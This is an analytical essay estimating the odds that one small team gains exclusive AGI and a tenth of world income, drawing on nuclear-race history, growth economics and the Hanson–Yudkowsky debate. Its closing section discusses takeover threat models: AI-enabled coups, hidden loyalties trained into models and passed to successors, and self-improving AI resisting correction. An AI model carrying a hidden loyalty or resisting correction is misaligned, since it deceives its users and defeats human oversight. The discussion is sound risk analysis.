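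AI also helps rivals catch up. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A fix reveals to a skilled reader where the flaw was, and the model could work out how to exploit it. If AI becomes equally good at reconstructing a training method from a few clues, rivals may be able to copy a breakthrough in less than the four months between o1 and R1.

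### How long nuclear and rocket leads lasted

Bostrom compares the race for superintelligence with the races for nuclear weapons and rockets. Those earlier races are fairly good evidence on secrecy, since governments spent heavily to protect the technology and their rivals spent heavily to get it.

| Achievement | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
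| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |
| Missiles with several separately aimed warheads, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | 5 years |

Third place often took far longer. China didn't put a person in orbit until 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union.

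The United States kept its lead in fission bombs for four years, even though information leaked in nearly every way it could. The explosions over Japan proved that the bomb worked, the US government published a general account of the project within days, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet agents details of the plutonium design. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the American one. The delay came mostly from building reactors and producing plutonium. The Soviet lead in satellites was short because the United States already had rockets that were nearly ready.

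An AI team's rivals usually own large data centres already, so if all they lack is an idea, they can start using it as soon as they have it. An AI lead would last as long as the American lead in fission bombs only if rivals also had to build something slow to build, such as a new kind of chip or a very large dataset. But a small team that needed such things would find it hard to meet the third condition.

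Bostrom's conclusion depends on the speed of the takeoff. If a system could go from human level to far beyond it in hours or days, the first project would almost certainly finish before the next one began, because even the shortest leads in the table lasted months. If the process took years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. At speeds in between, either outcome is possible. If training runs take up to three months, the typical lead of a few weeks on Epoch AI's index wouldn't be enough for the first project to finish before the next one began, although the gap in ability between them would grow as progress sped up.

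None of the three near misses stayed exclusive for a year, but this is limited evidence about how long a team could keep a secret, because Google published the transformer and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method. Only OpenAI tried to protect its idea, and a rival matched it about four months after the release. If an advance met the first three conditions, there seems to be a 10% to 30% chance that one team would keep it to itself for a year or use a shorter lead to stop the others. The chance might be close to 50% for a very small team that had a neglected idea and released nothing, and below 10% for a group inside a large company that sold the result.

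## How a lead in AI could become a large share of world income

A team could keep a breakthrough to itself for a year and still earn little from it. The fifth condition requires the team to capture at least 10% of world income for at least a year, and no company has come close to that.

### AI revenue against world GDP

The International Monetary Fund's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecast world output of $126.3 trillion for the year. By October the forecast was above $128 trillion, according to Visual Capitalist's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). Ten per cent of that is about $12.8 trillion.

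In late September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, or about 0.05% of world GDP. Reuters had reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion in July. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so the figures are uncertain. If Axios is right, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 180-fold to reach $12.8 trillion.

These figures also overstate what the companies earn. Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it shows what a company would take in over a year if sales stayed level. Revenue also isn't income, because GDP counts only value added, as FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) notes. A company's value added is its revenue minus what it pays other firms for supplies and services. If a company sells $70 billion of AI services and pays $50 billion for rented computers,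 electricity and other services, it adds $20 billion, or 0.016% of world GDP.

Even the biggest companies are far below the threshold. Walmart took in $681 billion in the year to January 2025, more than any other company. That was about 0.6% of world GDP, and most of it went to suppliers. In the discussion of *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, one participant dismissed Google as an example of a dominant first mover because its revenue was only $29 billion. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in over $400 billion in 2025, so even one of the most successful companies in history doubled its revenue fewer than four times in about fifteen years.

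### Twenty-three doublings

A small team would need many more. Suppose a project earns one ten-millionth of world income, which is $12.8 million a year, and the rest of the world doesn't grow.

| Doublings | Project's annual income | Share of world income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.8 million | 0.00001% |
| 10 | $13 billion | 0.01% |
| 16 | $840 billion | 0.7% |
| 20 | $13 trillion | 9.5% |
| 23 | $107 trillion | 46% |

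The project's share passes 10% of world income just after the twentieth doubling, and the project earns as much as the rest of the world combined just after the twenty-third. Reaching that second point takes about two years at one doubling a month, or about 23 weeks at one a week. At the monthly pace, the project would still earn less than 1% of world income after sixteen months, then pass 10% about four months later.

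Ordinary growth elsewhere would hardly delay the project. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. If the project doubled every month, two years of such growth would delay it by about three days. But if the rest of the world also had powerful AI and its economy doubled every two months, the project would need almost four years to catch up.

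The project's yearly value added has to double repeatedly. Copies of a program are cheap, so the first doublings could come from selling more of the same service. Later ones would also need electricity, chips, factories and customers.

The world generates electricity at an average rate of about 3,500 gigawatts. If a project started with a one-gigawatt data centre and its power use grew in step with its income, it would need all of that electricity after twelve doublings. Better chips and algorithms could delay that point. The ultimate limit on energy is very distant, since people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground (Trammell and Korinek 2023, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*). The more practical limit is how fast anyone could build power stations. Chip factories are at least as hard to build, because they usually take years and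 need equipment from several countries.

In the growth models that Trammell and Korinek review, once machines can replace workers completely, growth depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year and how much of the output its owners reinvest. For the number of machines to double every month, each machine has to build another in a month and the owners have to reinvest everything. If half of the output went to customers, investors and taxes, doubling would take two months.

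Scarce natural resources slow this down. Payments for them now make up less than 5% of world income. In a version of the model where that share is fixed at 5%, full automation raises long-run growth from about 1.5 times the rate of technological progress to 20 times that rate. If technology improved by 1% a year, output would grow by 20% a year. For output to keep doubling every month, technology would have to improve at a rate of about 40% a year. One project could grow faster than the whole economy for a while by buying resources from others, but the price of those resources would rise as it bought more.

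Demand also limits the project's income. If the price of AI work halves each time the project doubles its supply, its income doesn't grow. Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that more of the same good can be worth less and less. People in the Mongol Golden Horde would rather have had five horses than one, but no number of horses would have let them live as well as a middle-class American does today. The project would therefore have to keep entering new industries, which requires the wide generality of the second condition.

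A project's income might also grow slowly while its system can do only parts of jobs, then jump once it can do complete ones. Trammell gives the example of a researcher who has to explain an idea in an email and then discuss it in a video call. An AI that can write only the email may save her no time, because she still has to learn the email's wording before the call, but an AI that can do both replaces the whole job.

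### How little innovators usually keep

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) how much of the gain from new technology goes to innovators. When an innovation lowers the cost of producing something, the innovator keeps whatever part of the saving doesn't reach customers through lower prices. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits in American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 and found that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain. He judged that this share then shrank by about 20% a year as others imitated them, leaving them with around 2.2% of the total gain over time.

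If that applied to AGI, the fifth condition could not be met, however valuable the breakthrough was. An innovator who kept 7% of the gain would receive only 3.5% of world income if the innovation doubled world output, and 7% if it were infinitely valuable. To receive 10% of world income, an innovator who keeps 20% of the gain has to double world output, while one who keeps half has to raise it by a quarter.

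But the estimate is an average that includes many improvements nobody could protect, and some innovators, such as the owners of drug patents, keep far more. It also depends on the assumed rate of 20% a year. It covers only the extra profit from the innovation itself, whereas the fifth condition also counts wages and the ordinary return on any factories or land the team buys.

A company can also gain more than its innovation adds to the economy. Trammell suggests that without Amazon, everyone might shop at Walmart and be only slightly worse off, yet Amazon's founder became extremely rich. An AI project could likewise take income from existing firms by being a little better than they are. It could then gain a large share of world income without an enormous increase in world output.

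### Competition and the price of AI work

How much a seller can charge depends mainly on the customer's next best option. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it, $10 with a rival's AI and $1 with the leading team's AI. The leading team can charge just under $10, or almost $100 if the rival disappears.

AI companies now have strong rivals. At its release, DeepSeek's R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words), against $60 for OpenAI's similar o1. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. The IMF lists a reassessment of AI's profitability among the main risks to the world economy.

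Some of the money also goes to suppliers. Khaleej Times reports that AI investment led the IMF to raise its growth forecasts, especially for countries that supply the hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. In the United States, large imports offset part of the boost to growth.

A team with the only AGI could charge close to human wages for the AI's work, because its customers' next best option would be human workers. People earn somewhat more than half of world income by working. If the AI did a fifth of that work at close to human wages, and cost little to run, the team would reach the threshold of 10% of world income. But supplying so much labour would lower wages, and with them the price the team could charge.

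The team could also do the work itself instead of selling access to its AI. For example, it could run an accounting firm and charge the full price of an audit rather than the subscription fee a software supplier would get. Hanson's imaginary company UberTool planned to do this. Keeping the AI in-house would also make it harder to copy, since rivals would see only finished products. Nordhaus's data contain no innovator that could enter most industries at once, so his average may be a poor guide to such a team.

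Most production still needs physical things that the team wouldn't own. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a scenario in which American AI systems tell workers in German factories how to build better robots. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain. If several companies offered the same service, the German factory owners might keep most of it. Either way, the robots and any robots they built would be in Germany. The team could buy the factories, but the owners would want a high price once they understood how much the factories' value was about to rise.

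### Theft and force

A team might also try to steal income. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, one of the largest thefts ever. Stealing $12.8 trillion a year would take about 23 such thefts a day. Long before that, banks would freeze accounts and reverse payments, and any money the team kept would be worthless because nobody would accept it.

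Theft makes much more sense as a way to get started. A project that earns $12.8 million a year would gain more than a century's income from one theft as large as the one from Bybit. The stolen money would be existing wealth, not part of the year's world income, so only what the project earned by investing it would count towards the fifth condition.

Someone with a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead great enough to dominate the world, could use force on a much larger scale, for example by taxing all income at 10%. The tax would be a tenth of the value added in the world that year, so it would meet the fifth condition even if the holder produced nothing. But a team might have this advantage and never use it to collect income.

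The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and also had the largest economy. It didn't demand payment from the rest of the world. From 1948 it gave Western Europe around $13 billion in aid, and its share of world output fell over the following decades. One reason is that it chose not to use the bomb to extract payment. Another is that a conqueror needs people to run factories, govern and collect taxes, which bombs can't do. An AGI might be able to do that work itself.

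The East India Company is probably the private company that has come closest to capturing a large share of world income. A participant in the *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* discussion suggested it as a first mover of the industrial era. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000. By 1820 it controlled much of India, which then produced about 16% of world output, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison. But the company received only the taxes, a fraction of that output, and it had needed two centuries and a very large army to gain that control. To do the same, a team of programmers would need its own weapons, robots or soldiers, unless it could use computers to take control of other people's. Governments would also have strong reasons to stop the team early.

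### Who gained from farming and industry

Hanson thinks the gains from farming and industry spread more evenly than those from the rise of humans. People could copy farming and industry, so large parts of the world grew together. Humans displaced their closest relatives because other primates couldn't copy the human brain.

His critics object that small groups did displace everyone else. Perhaps a few thousand people in East Africa were the ancestors of all humans alive today. Farming in the Middle East began among somewhere between 100,000 and a million people, and hardly any hunter-gatherers remain. Industry began among a few million people in Britain. On this view, small parts of the world grew and took over, rather than large parts growing together.

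The objection is partly right. In Britain, farmers whose ancestors came from around the Aegean replaced most of the earlier population after about 4000 BC. But farming had taken more than four thousand years to spread there from the Middle East, and other peoples invented it separately in China, New Guinea and the Americas. The first Middle Eastern farmers also made up between 2% and 20% of a world population of perhaps five million. By comparison, the third condition's limit of 1,000 people is about one eight-millionth of today's population.

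The Industrial Revolution is better documented. In Maddison's estimates, Britain produced about 3% of world output in 1700, 5% in 1820 and 9% at its peak around 1870. So Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, never reached the fifth condition's threshold at home, even at its peak more than 150 years after the first practical steam engine. The United States, which adopted British methods and later developed many of its own, went from about 2% in 1820 to 27% in 1950. Maddison adjusted these figures for differences in prices between countries. At market exchange rates, the American share was around 40% in 1960 and is about 25% now.

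Innovation has been far more concentrated than income. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia, with the date and place of each. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries at a time produced half of the world's innovations, although they had less than 10% of its people and a minority of its output. Canada and Australia became rich with few innovations of their own. Other countries also tended to grow faster after the leading country innovated more, which suggests its ideas spread.

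This is good evidence for Hanson's view, but it may apply less well to periods of faster innovation. In the model that Buera and colleagues fit to their data, ideas take time to cross borders. If innovation speeds up and the delay stays the same, incomes diverge, because other countries are missing more new ideas at any given time. They think this helps explain why Europe and its offshoots pulled so far ahead after 1800. A very fast AI takeoff could have the same effect in months.

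### Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest

Forethought examines whether an AI leader could outgrow everyone else without using force. Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep the same shares of world output. But if AI lets each economy turn its output into more workers, growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. The largest economy then grows fastest and extends its lead, much as the leader did in the earlier model of two projects that share nothing.

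Suppose one bloc produces 60% of world output and the other 40%, and each one's output grows at a rate proportional to its square. The first bloc's share rises to about 86% by the time its output has grown tenfold, and to 98% by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

The leader needs more than half of world output at the start, since otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. The United States has a quarter. The essay argues that the United States could reach about 70%, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Eight times the American share would be an impossible 200%, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%. The comparison is generous, because in Maddison's estimates Britain's share took from 1500 to 1870 to rise eightfold, and rose only about threefold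 between 1700 and 1870.

Forethought finds the most convincing objection to be that other countries would copy the leader's technology. It concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks preventing leaks would be easier if superintelligent AIs did all the sensitive work, because no people could leak it. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

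A single company would have a harder task. Forethought expects that the company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might strengthen by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging rivals. Before the monopoly ended, it would then have to accumulate more machines, buildings and other physical capital than the rest of the world. The world has about $400 trillion of this capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

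The essay estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, so the same growth would take nine years. It calls success plausible but unlikely, though a later note adds that faster doubling looks more plausible once AI has rapidly improved its own software. A company has one advantage over a country because its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up.

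Ten per cent of world income is an easier target than half. To reach it, a team would need capital equal to a ninth of the rest of the world's, or about $44 trillion, which is five or six doublings from $1 trillion. But a team that met the third condition would have spent at most somewhat over $10 billion a year. If it started with $10 billion of capital, it would need about twelve doublings, which would take a year at one doubling a month. Money from investors could reduce that by several doublings, but the team would have to give up some secrecy to show them what it had.

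The first four conditions also don't guarantee AGI. An advance worth three years of progress could help with half of all mental work but still need human supervision, in which case competition from ordinary workers would keep its price down. If a team met these conditions, the chance that it would also receive 10% of world income for a year seems to be 5% to 20%. Someone who expects machines that copy themselves within weeks, or an AI that would take what it wanted by force, might put the chance above 50%. It should be close to zero for someone who expects physical capital to take a year or more to double, unless the team could hold its lead for many years.

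## How to combine the conditions into one estimate

This section combines the rough probabilities of the five conditions into one estimate. The most direct method would be to count how often past projects have met all five conditions, without estimating each one separately. Hanson asked believers in local foom for this kind of evidence in 2016.

### The dataset Hanson asked for

Each row of the dataset would describe one software innovation. Hanson named five quantities to record, which could be measured like this:

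- scope: the share of paid mental work that the innovation improves
- cost: staff time and computing, including failed attempts
- value: the yearly gain to the makers and users
- team size: people and capital, in separate columns
- sharing: what the team took from outsiders, and what it published, sold or lost to them

The estimate depends on how often the extreme values occur together. Suppose small, secretive teams make 10% of innovations, 1% of innovations are enormously valuable, and 1% are useful almost everywhere. If these traits were unrelated, one innovation in 100,000 would have all three. If the most valuable innovations were usually also the most general, the figure could be closer to one in 1,000. Hanson challenged others to show that some group of AI projects has this combination more often than other software does.

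Nobody seems to have built this dataset, though parts of it exist. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* offers a database of revenue, funding, staff and computing power, updated in November 2026, and a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. But these figures describe whole companies, so they can't separate the cost of o1 from OpenAI's other costs. Citation counts cover single innovations, but they measure influence on other researchers, not economic value. Scope would be the hardest column to fill, because companies rarely sell one improvement separately.

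The most secretive projects would also be missing. A dataset compiled in 1990 would have credited public-key cryptography entirely to academics, since GCHQ's earlier work was still secret.

Even a large dataset might not settle the question. If 10,000 past projects include no case of the extreme combination, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit with 95% confidence). At that rate, 1,000 serious AI projects started over twenty years would have a 26% chance of producing at least one case. Lowering that chance below 1% would require data on several hundred thousand past projects, again with no such case.

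AGI may also be a new kind of software, in which case a dataset of past software might contain nothing like it, just as a complete list of the explosives made before 1945 would have contained nothing like the atomic bomb. A dataset would still be worth having, because it could show whether AI projects are moving towards the extreme combination. Until someone builds one, we can estimate the conditions one at a time instead.

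### Why the conditions depend on each other

The chance that all five conditions hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. This rule is always correct, but people make mistakes when they estimate the chance of a later condition without assuming that the earlier ones hold.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that intelligence rests on a compact general principle that a small team could discover. If it does, each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of holding. If it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each condition's overall chance is then 24% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1). Multiplying the five 24% chances together gives about 0.08%, but the correct answer is about 6.6% (0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.1⁵), which is about 82 times as high.

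The next table shows where the difference comes from. Each condition that holds is evidence for the compact principle, and so makes the next condition more likely.

| Condition | Chance that the principle exists, given the earlier conditions | Chance of this condition | Chance of all conditions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 24% | 24% |
| Second | 67% | 57% | 13.6% |
| Third | 94% | 76% | 10.3% |
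| Fourth | 99.2% | 79% | 8.2% |
| Fifth | 99.9% | 80% | 6.6% |

In reality, a cause that makes some conditions more likely can also make others less likely. A compact principle would make a large, general advance by a small team more likely, but rivals could also discover or copy it more easily, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. If the fourth condition, exclusivity, had only a 10% chance when the principle exists, the total in this illustration would fall from 6.6% to 0.8%. Dependence can therefore raise or lower an estimate, so the estimate should account for how a single cause affects every condition.

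### The multiple-stage fallacy and its opposite

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into steps. His example was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, the chance of getting through all six is 1 in 64, or just under 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

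*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's list of mistakes people make when they estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They ignore the earlier stages when they estimate the later ones. Even when they try to assume the earlier stages succeeded, they update less than they would if they saw it happen. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push the total towards zero by adding stages. Someone who never goes above 80% for any stage can't give a ten-stage event more than an 11% chance, however likely it is.

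Jeff Kaufman wrote the essay in response to Yudkowsky's criticism of his estimate of how likely cryonics, the freezing of people after death for later revival, is to work. He replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had wanted cryonics to look promising. He granted that it is hard to fully imagine a world where several surprising things have already happened. But he defended the method, saying that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure.

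Readers are most likely to adjust too little when estimating the last condition for local foom. If the earlier conditions have been met, a small team has had sole use, perhaps for a year, of a system that greatly helps with half of all mental work. Hanson would then have been wrong about several things, and readers should take Yudkowsky's expectations about what happens next more seriously.

Overlooked routes are a smaller problem here. The conditions already allow for a cluster of advances instead of one, a short lead if the team uses it to stop rivals, and income taken by force as well as earned from sales. Counting only one attempt also changes the estimate little, although a second large advance could succeed where the first failed. If such advances come at 2% a year, the expected number in twenty years is 0.4, which is close to the 33% chance of at least one.

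The opposite error is to treat a vivid story as a single event. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* explains that two things can never be more likely to happen together than either is alone, yet people sometimes judge that they are. "A small team takes over the world economy" must be at least as likely as "a small team finds the brain's learning algorithm, hides it, and takes over the world economy". The longer story can still feel more plausible because it explains how the takeover happens. Even if each of five conditions has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is only about 33%.

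Hanson makes a similar objection in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He argues that very lumpy advances, very broad advances, and powerful technologies kept secret for long are each rare, so a technology with all three traits must be rarer still. That is true, but how much rarer depends on whether the traits tend to occur together. One reader of the essay thought lumpiness and breadth did, since an AI able to improve itself would probably also progress quickly.

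Yudkowsky's side has used the same kind of argument. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of his at MIRI, listed what a gradual takeoff would require. AI would have to become good enough to double world output in a year, it would have to remain short of superintelligence for at least four years, companies would have to use it widely in that time, and regulators would have to let them. Bensinger concluded that Yudkowsky would consider all this far less than 30% likely. If each side breaks only the outcome it doubts into separate conditions, both outcomes can look improbable. A useful check is to break down the main alternatives as well and see whether the probabilities add up to about 100%.

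### Which past cases to compare AGI with

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to a new one. The choice of reference class can affect the estimate more than the multiplication does. For the first condition, citation data fitted with a lognormal curve give a probability below one in 50 million over twenty years. The most concentrated invention data give about 17%, and AI's own record suggests 10% to 33% before allowing for self-improvement.

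Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that innovation in general, computer science and AI were all relevant classes. By default, he expected future AI progress to look like past progress in computer science. He accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it was in line with seventy years of lumps in computing.

The rise of humans leads to a very different answer. Of the three great changes in human history (the rise of humans, farming and industry), arguably only the first ended with one small group's descendants replacing all their rivals. If AGI is a fourth such change, a natural first guess is that it has a one in three chance of being local. But with only three cases, someone who began with no idea how often such changes are local should end up with a 90% range of 10% to 75% for that rate. The rise of humans also took hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody was trying to copy the leaders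 during that time.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes the disagreement behind these choices. Psychologists have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they ask when they finished last year. Picturing the details of this year's shopping makes them more optimistic and less accurate. Hanson favours the first method, called the "outside view", and warns that it is too easy to invent new theories about distant events. He wants forecasters to use concepts that have already worked on familiar events.

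Yudkowsky's answer draws on the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, governments expected higher inflation to reduce unemployment, because the two had moved in opposite directions in the past. When policy changed, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the old pattern no longer held. Yudkowsky argues that trends in computing depend in the same way on the people doing the research. If computers double in speed every 18 months while human engineers design them, and the engineers then become programs running on those computers, the next doublings should take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on. The speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe that figure, but he does think progress would become faster than the old trend.

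Like the evidence on self-improvement, this argument strongly supports fast progress but gives much weaker support to the idea that it would happen within one small team. In his Quillette essay, Hanson says that in the Industrial Revolution and the computer age, "fast" has not meant "lumpy".

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an essay from early 2023, objects that nobody has a rule for when a historical trend applies. To judge whether one 100-megaton bomb on New York could cause human extinction, you would look at its physical effects, not at how long past economic transitions took. The essay concludes that you have to understand how something works before choosing a reference class. A commenter replied that this leaves no basis for estimating rates, and that a mere possibility can't justify combining several unlikely assumptions.

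The objection shows that a reference class can't prove local foom impossible, but it doesn't supply another number. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes from the two men's record that relying on concepts with proven predictive power looks like "a pretty good policy". That is a reason to start from software and AI, then give some weight to the possibility that they are the wrong comparison.

### Probabilities that people have stated

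Few people have put numbers on local foom, and most published figures are for a fast takeoff, which is a different event.

| Whose view | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, as others reported it | Undated | AI built by a very small group grows very quickly from a millionth of the world economy or less and takes over the world | About 1% |
| Hanson | April 2023 | An AI finds a vastly faster way to improve itself, becomes an agent whose goals change radically, and destroys humanity | "Much less than one percent" |
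| Christiano | 2022 | Fast takeoff | About one in three |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster | Around 2021 | Fast takeoff in the everyday sense | 70% |
| Yudkowsky, as another participant guessed | Around 2021 | Fast takeoff in the everyday sense | 80%, with 5% for a gradual takeoff and 15% for something else |

Hanson's 2023 figure covers more assumptions than the five conditions do, so it should be lower than his estimate for a small team that becomes very rich. In *Foom Update* he called foom unlikely but not impossible, and gave no number.

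Christiano's figure comes from *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. He expects the second because someone will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already transform the world. But his test based on world output doesn't measure how concentrated the growth is. A hundred companies growing explosively together could fail it without any local foom. The definition also affects people's answers. Kokotajlo, for example, raised his figure from 70% to about 85% when he switched to the output test.

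No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to include a question about how concentrated advanced AI will be. The closest is the fourth wave of a large expert panel, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That wave included questions about how AI might speed up its own development, and about technology companies' valuations and hiring. A high valuation can reflect profits that investors expect decades from now, so it is weak evidence about one team's share of world income in a given year. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are even less useful here, because people who agree on the date can still completely disagree about how many companies will have it.

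### A worked estimate

The estimated probabilities of the five conditions, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, are 18% to 56% for a very large advance over twenty years, 25% to 50%, 50% to 80%, 10% to 30%, and 5% to 20%. Multiplying the low ends gives a 0.01% chance that all five hold, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.3%. These ranges mix two pictures of intelligence, and a separate estimate for each would be more informative.

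| | A compact principle exists | Intelligence has many separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this picture | 10% | 90% |
| Very large advance within twenty years | 50% | 25% |
| Wide generality | 80% | 25% |
| Made by a small group | 70% | 60% |
| Exclusive | 50% | 10% |
| A tenth of world income | 20% | 5% |
| All five | 2.8% | 0.02% |

Weighting the two columns by their probabilities gives about 0.3%, or one chance in 340 over twenty years. The overall chance of each condition, given the earlier ones, stays within its range. Multiplying the five unconditional chances would give about 0.05%, because it ignores the dependence between the conditions.

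The first column contributes almost 95% of the estimate, although that picture has only a 10% weight. The weight is a judgement that balances the evidence that brains learn a wide range of skills in a similar way against the enormous amounts of data, computing power and detailed work that the AI industry has needed. The total falls to 0.07% if the weight is 2% and rises to 0.9% if it is 30%. With the 30% weight, the total reaches 2% if a team with a compact principle also has an even chance of capturing the income. A convinced advocate might give the principle an 80% chance and each condition after that 80% as well, which produces a total of 26%.

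These figures include small groups inside large companies. If only independent organisations count, and the third condition's chance falls to 25% in the first column and 10% in the second, the estimate drops to about 0.1%.

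## What would follow if one team held most of the power of AGI

Local foom could deserve attention even at a probability of 0.3%, because its effects might be enormous and hard to reverse. If a team only just met the fifth condition, everyone else would still have 90% of world income and nearly all the soldiers. But suppose the team went further, until its AI could do more than all other people and machines combined.

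### Why outside checks might fail

Many organisations are far more powerful than any one person, yet outsiders rarely need to know how they work inside. In 2017, Hanson attributed this to law, competition, social norms and politics. People can sue an organisation that harms them, buy from someone else, shun it, or persuade a government to act against it.

These checks work because the organisation needs other people or is weaker than they are. A court can fine a company because the police could take over its offices. Customers can leave only if another company sells something similar. If one project were stronger than everyone else combined, nobody could enforce a judgment against it, and with AI to do its work, it would hardly need anyone's goodwill.

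The checks on the team's power probably wouldn't all fail at once. Competition would weaken first, as soon as rivals' products were clearly worse. Governments could still cut off the project's electricity or arrest its staff until it had its own power stations, factories and defences. Those take time to build, so outsiders might have months or years to act, but only if they knew about the project's lead.

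A project that got through this period could become a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world democracy, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine could all qualify. A team that earned a tenth of world income but still had to obey a government would not be a singleton.

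Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, but that wouldn't require local foom, since countries could also create one by agreement. His main worry about singletons is that nothing outside a bad one could correct it. When a single country adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries can overtake it, its people can leave, and better ideas can reach it from abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

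### If the team controls its AI

If the AI does what the team wants, the outcome depends on the team's aims and on which members can give orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power.

The team could seize political power by using loyal AI in place of human supporters. Past coup leaders needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of these people could refuse or warn others. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Using more copies of the AI wouldn't bring back the risk of refusal or exposure, because copies of a system trained to obey one person would probably all obey.

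An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning it appears to serve all its users but secretly serves one person or group. Anyone who controls the training could try to add one, and an AI that helps train its successors could pass it on. Armies and government offices might then rely on these systems for years before the loyalty mattered. In a team that sells nothing, the more immediate danger is that one member uses a hidden loyalty to take control from the others.

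Davidson and his colleagues also warn about exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. In a competitive industry, a few people would have to work to get such access, but the team behind a local foom would already have it.

Proposed remedies include training AI to refuse to help with a coup, even when the head of the company asks. The similarity of copies helps here, because if one refuses, nearly all of them will. Developers could also have outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and could give several independent groups access to the strongest systems. But a team could train the refusals away unless someone else had to approve the change, and a team of twenty may have no such person. The team would have to adopt such rules early, because nobody could force it to once it was stronger than everyone else.

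A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that people who attempt such a coup would make it easier for the AI to seize power for itself, because they would have to trust it with the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

### If nobody controls the AI

If the AI's aims differ from the team's, the outcome depends on the AI's aims. Engineers normally learn from the failures of weak systems before they build strong ones. If testers find 90% of the dangerous flaws in a design, and users, regulators and rivals find 90% of the rest in time to fix them, 1% of the flaws remain. If the system becomes too strong to correct before outsiders see it, 10% remain.

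Self-improvement makes the first design matter even more. If a system redesigns itself 100 times, with a 99% chance each time of keeping its original aims, it has a 37% chance of still having them at the end. Its designers could try to make it protect its aims, but if they had got those aims slightly wrong, it would resist correction. They would have to get the aims right and make them last before the rapid improvement began.

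Hanson agrees that if a small system could outgrow the whole world within months, safety might depend more on starting from a safe design.

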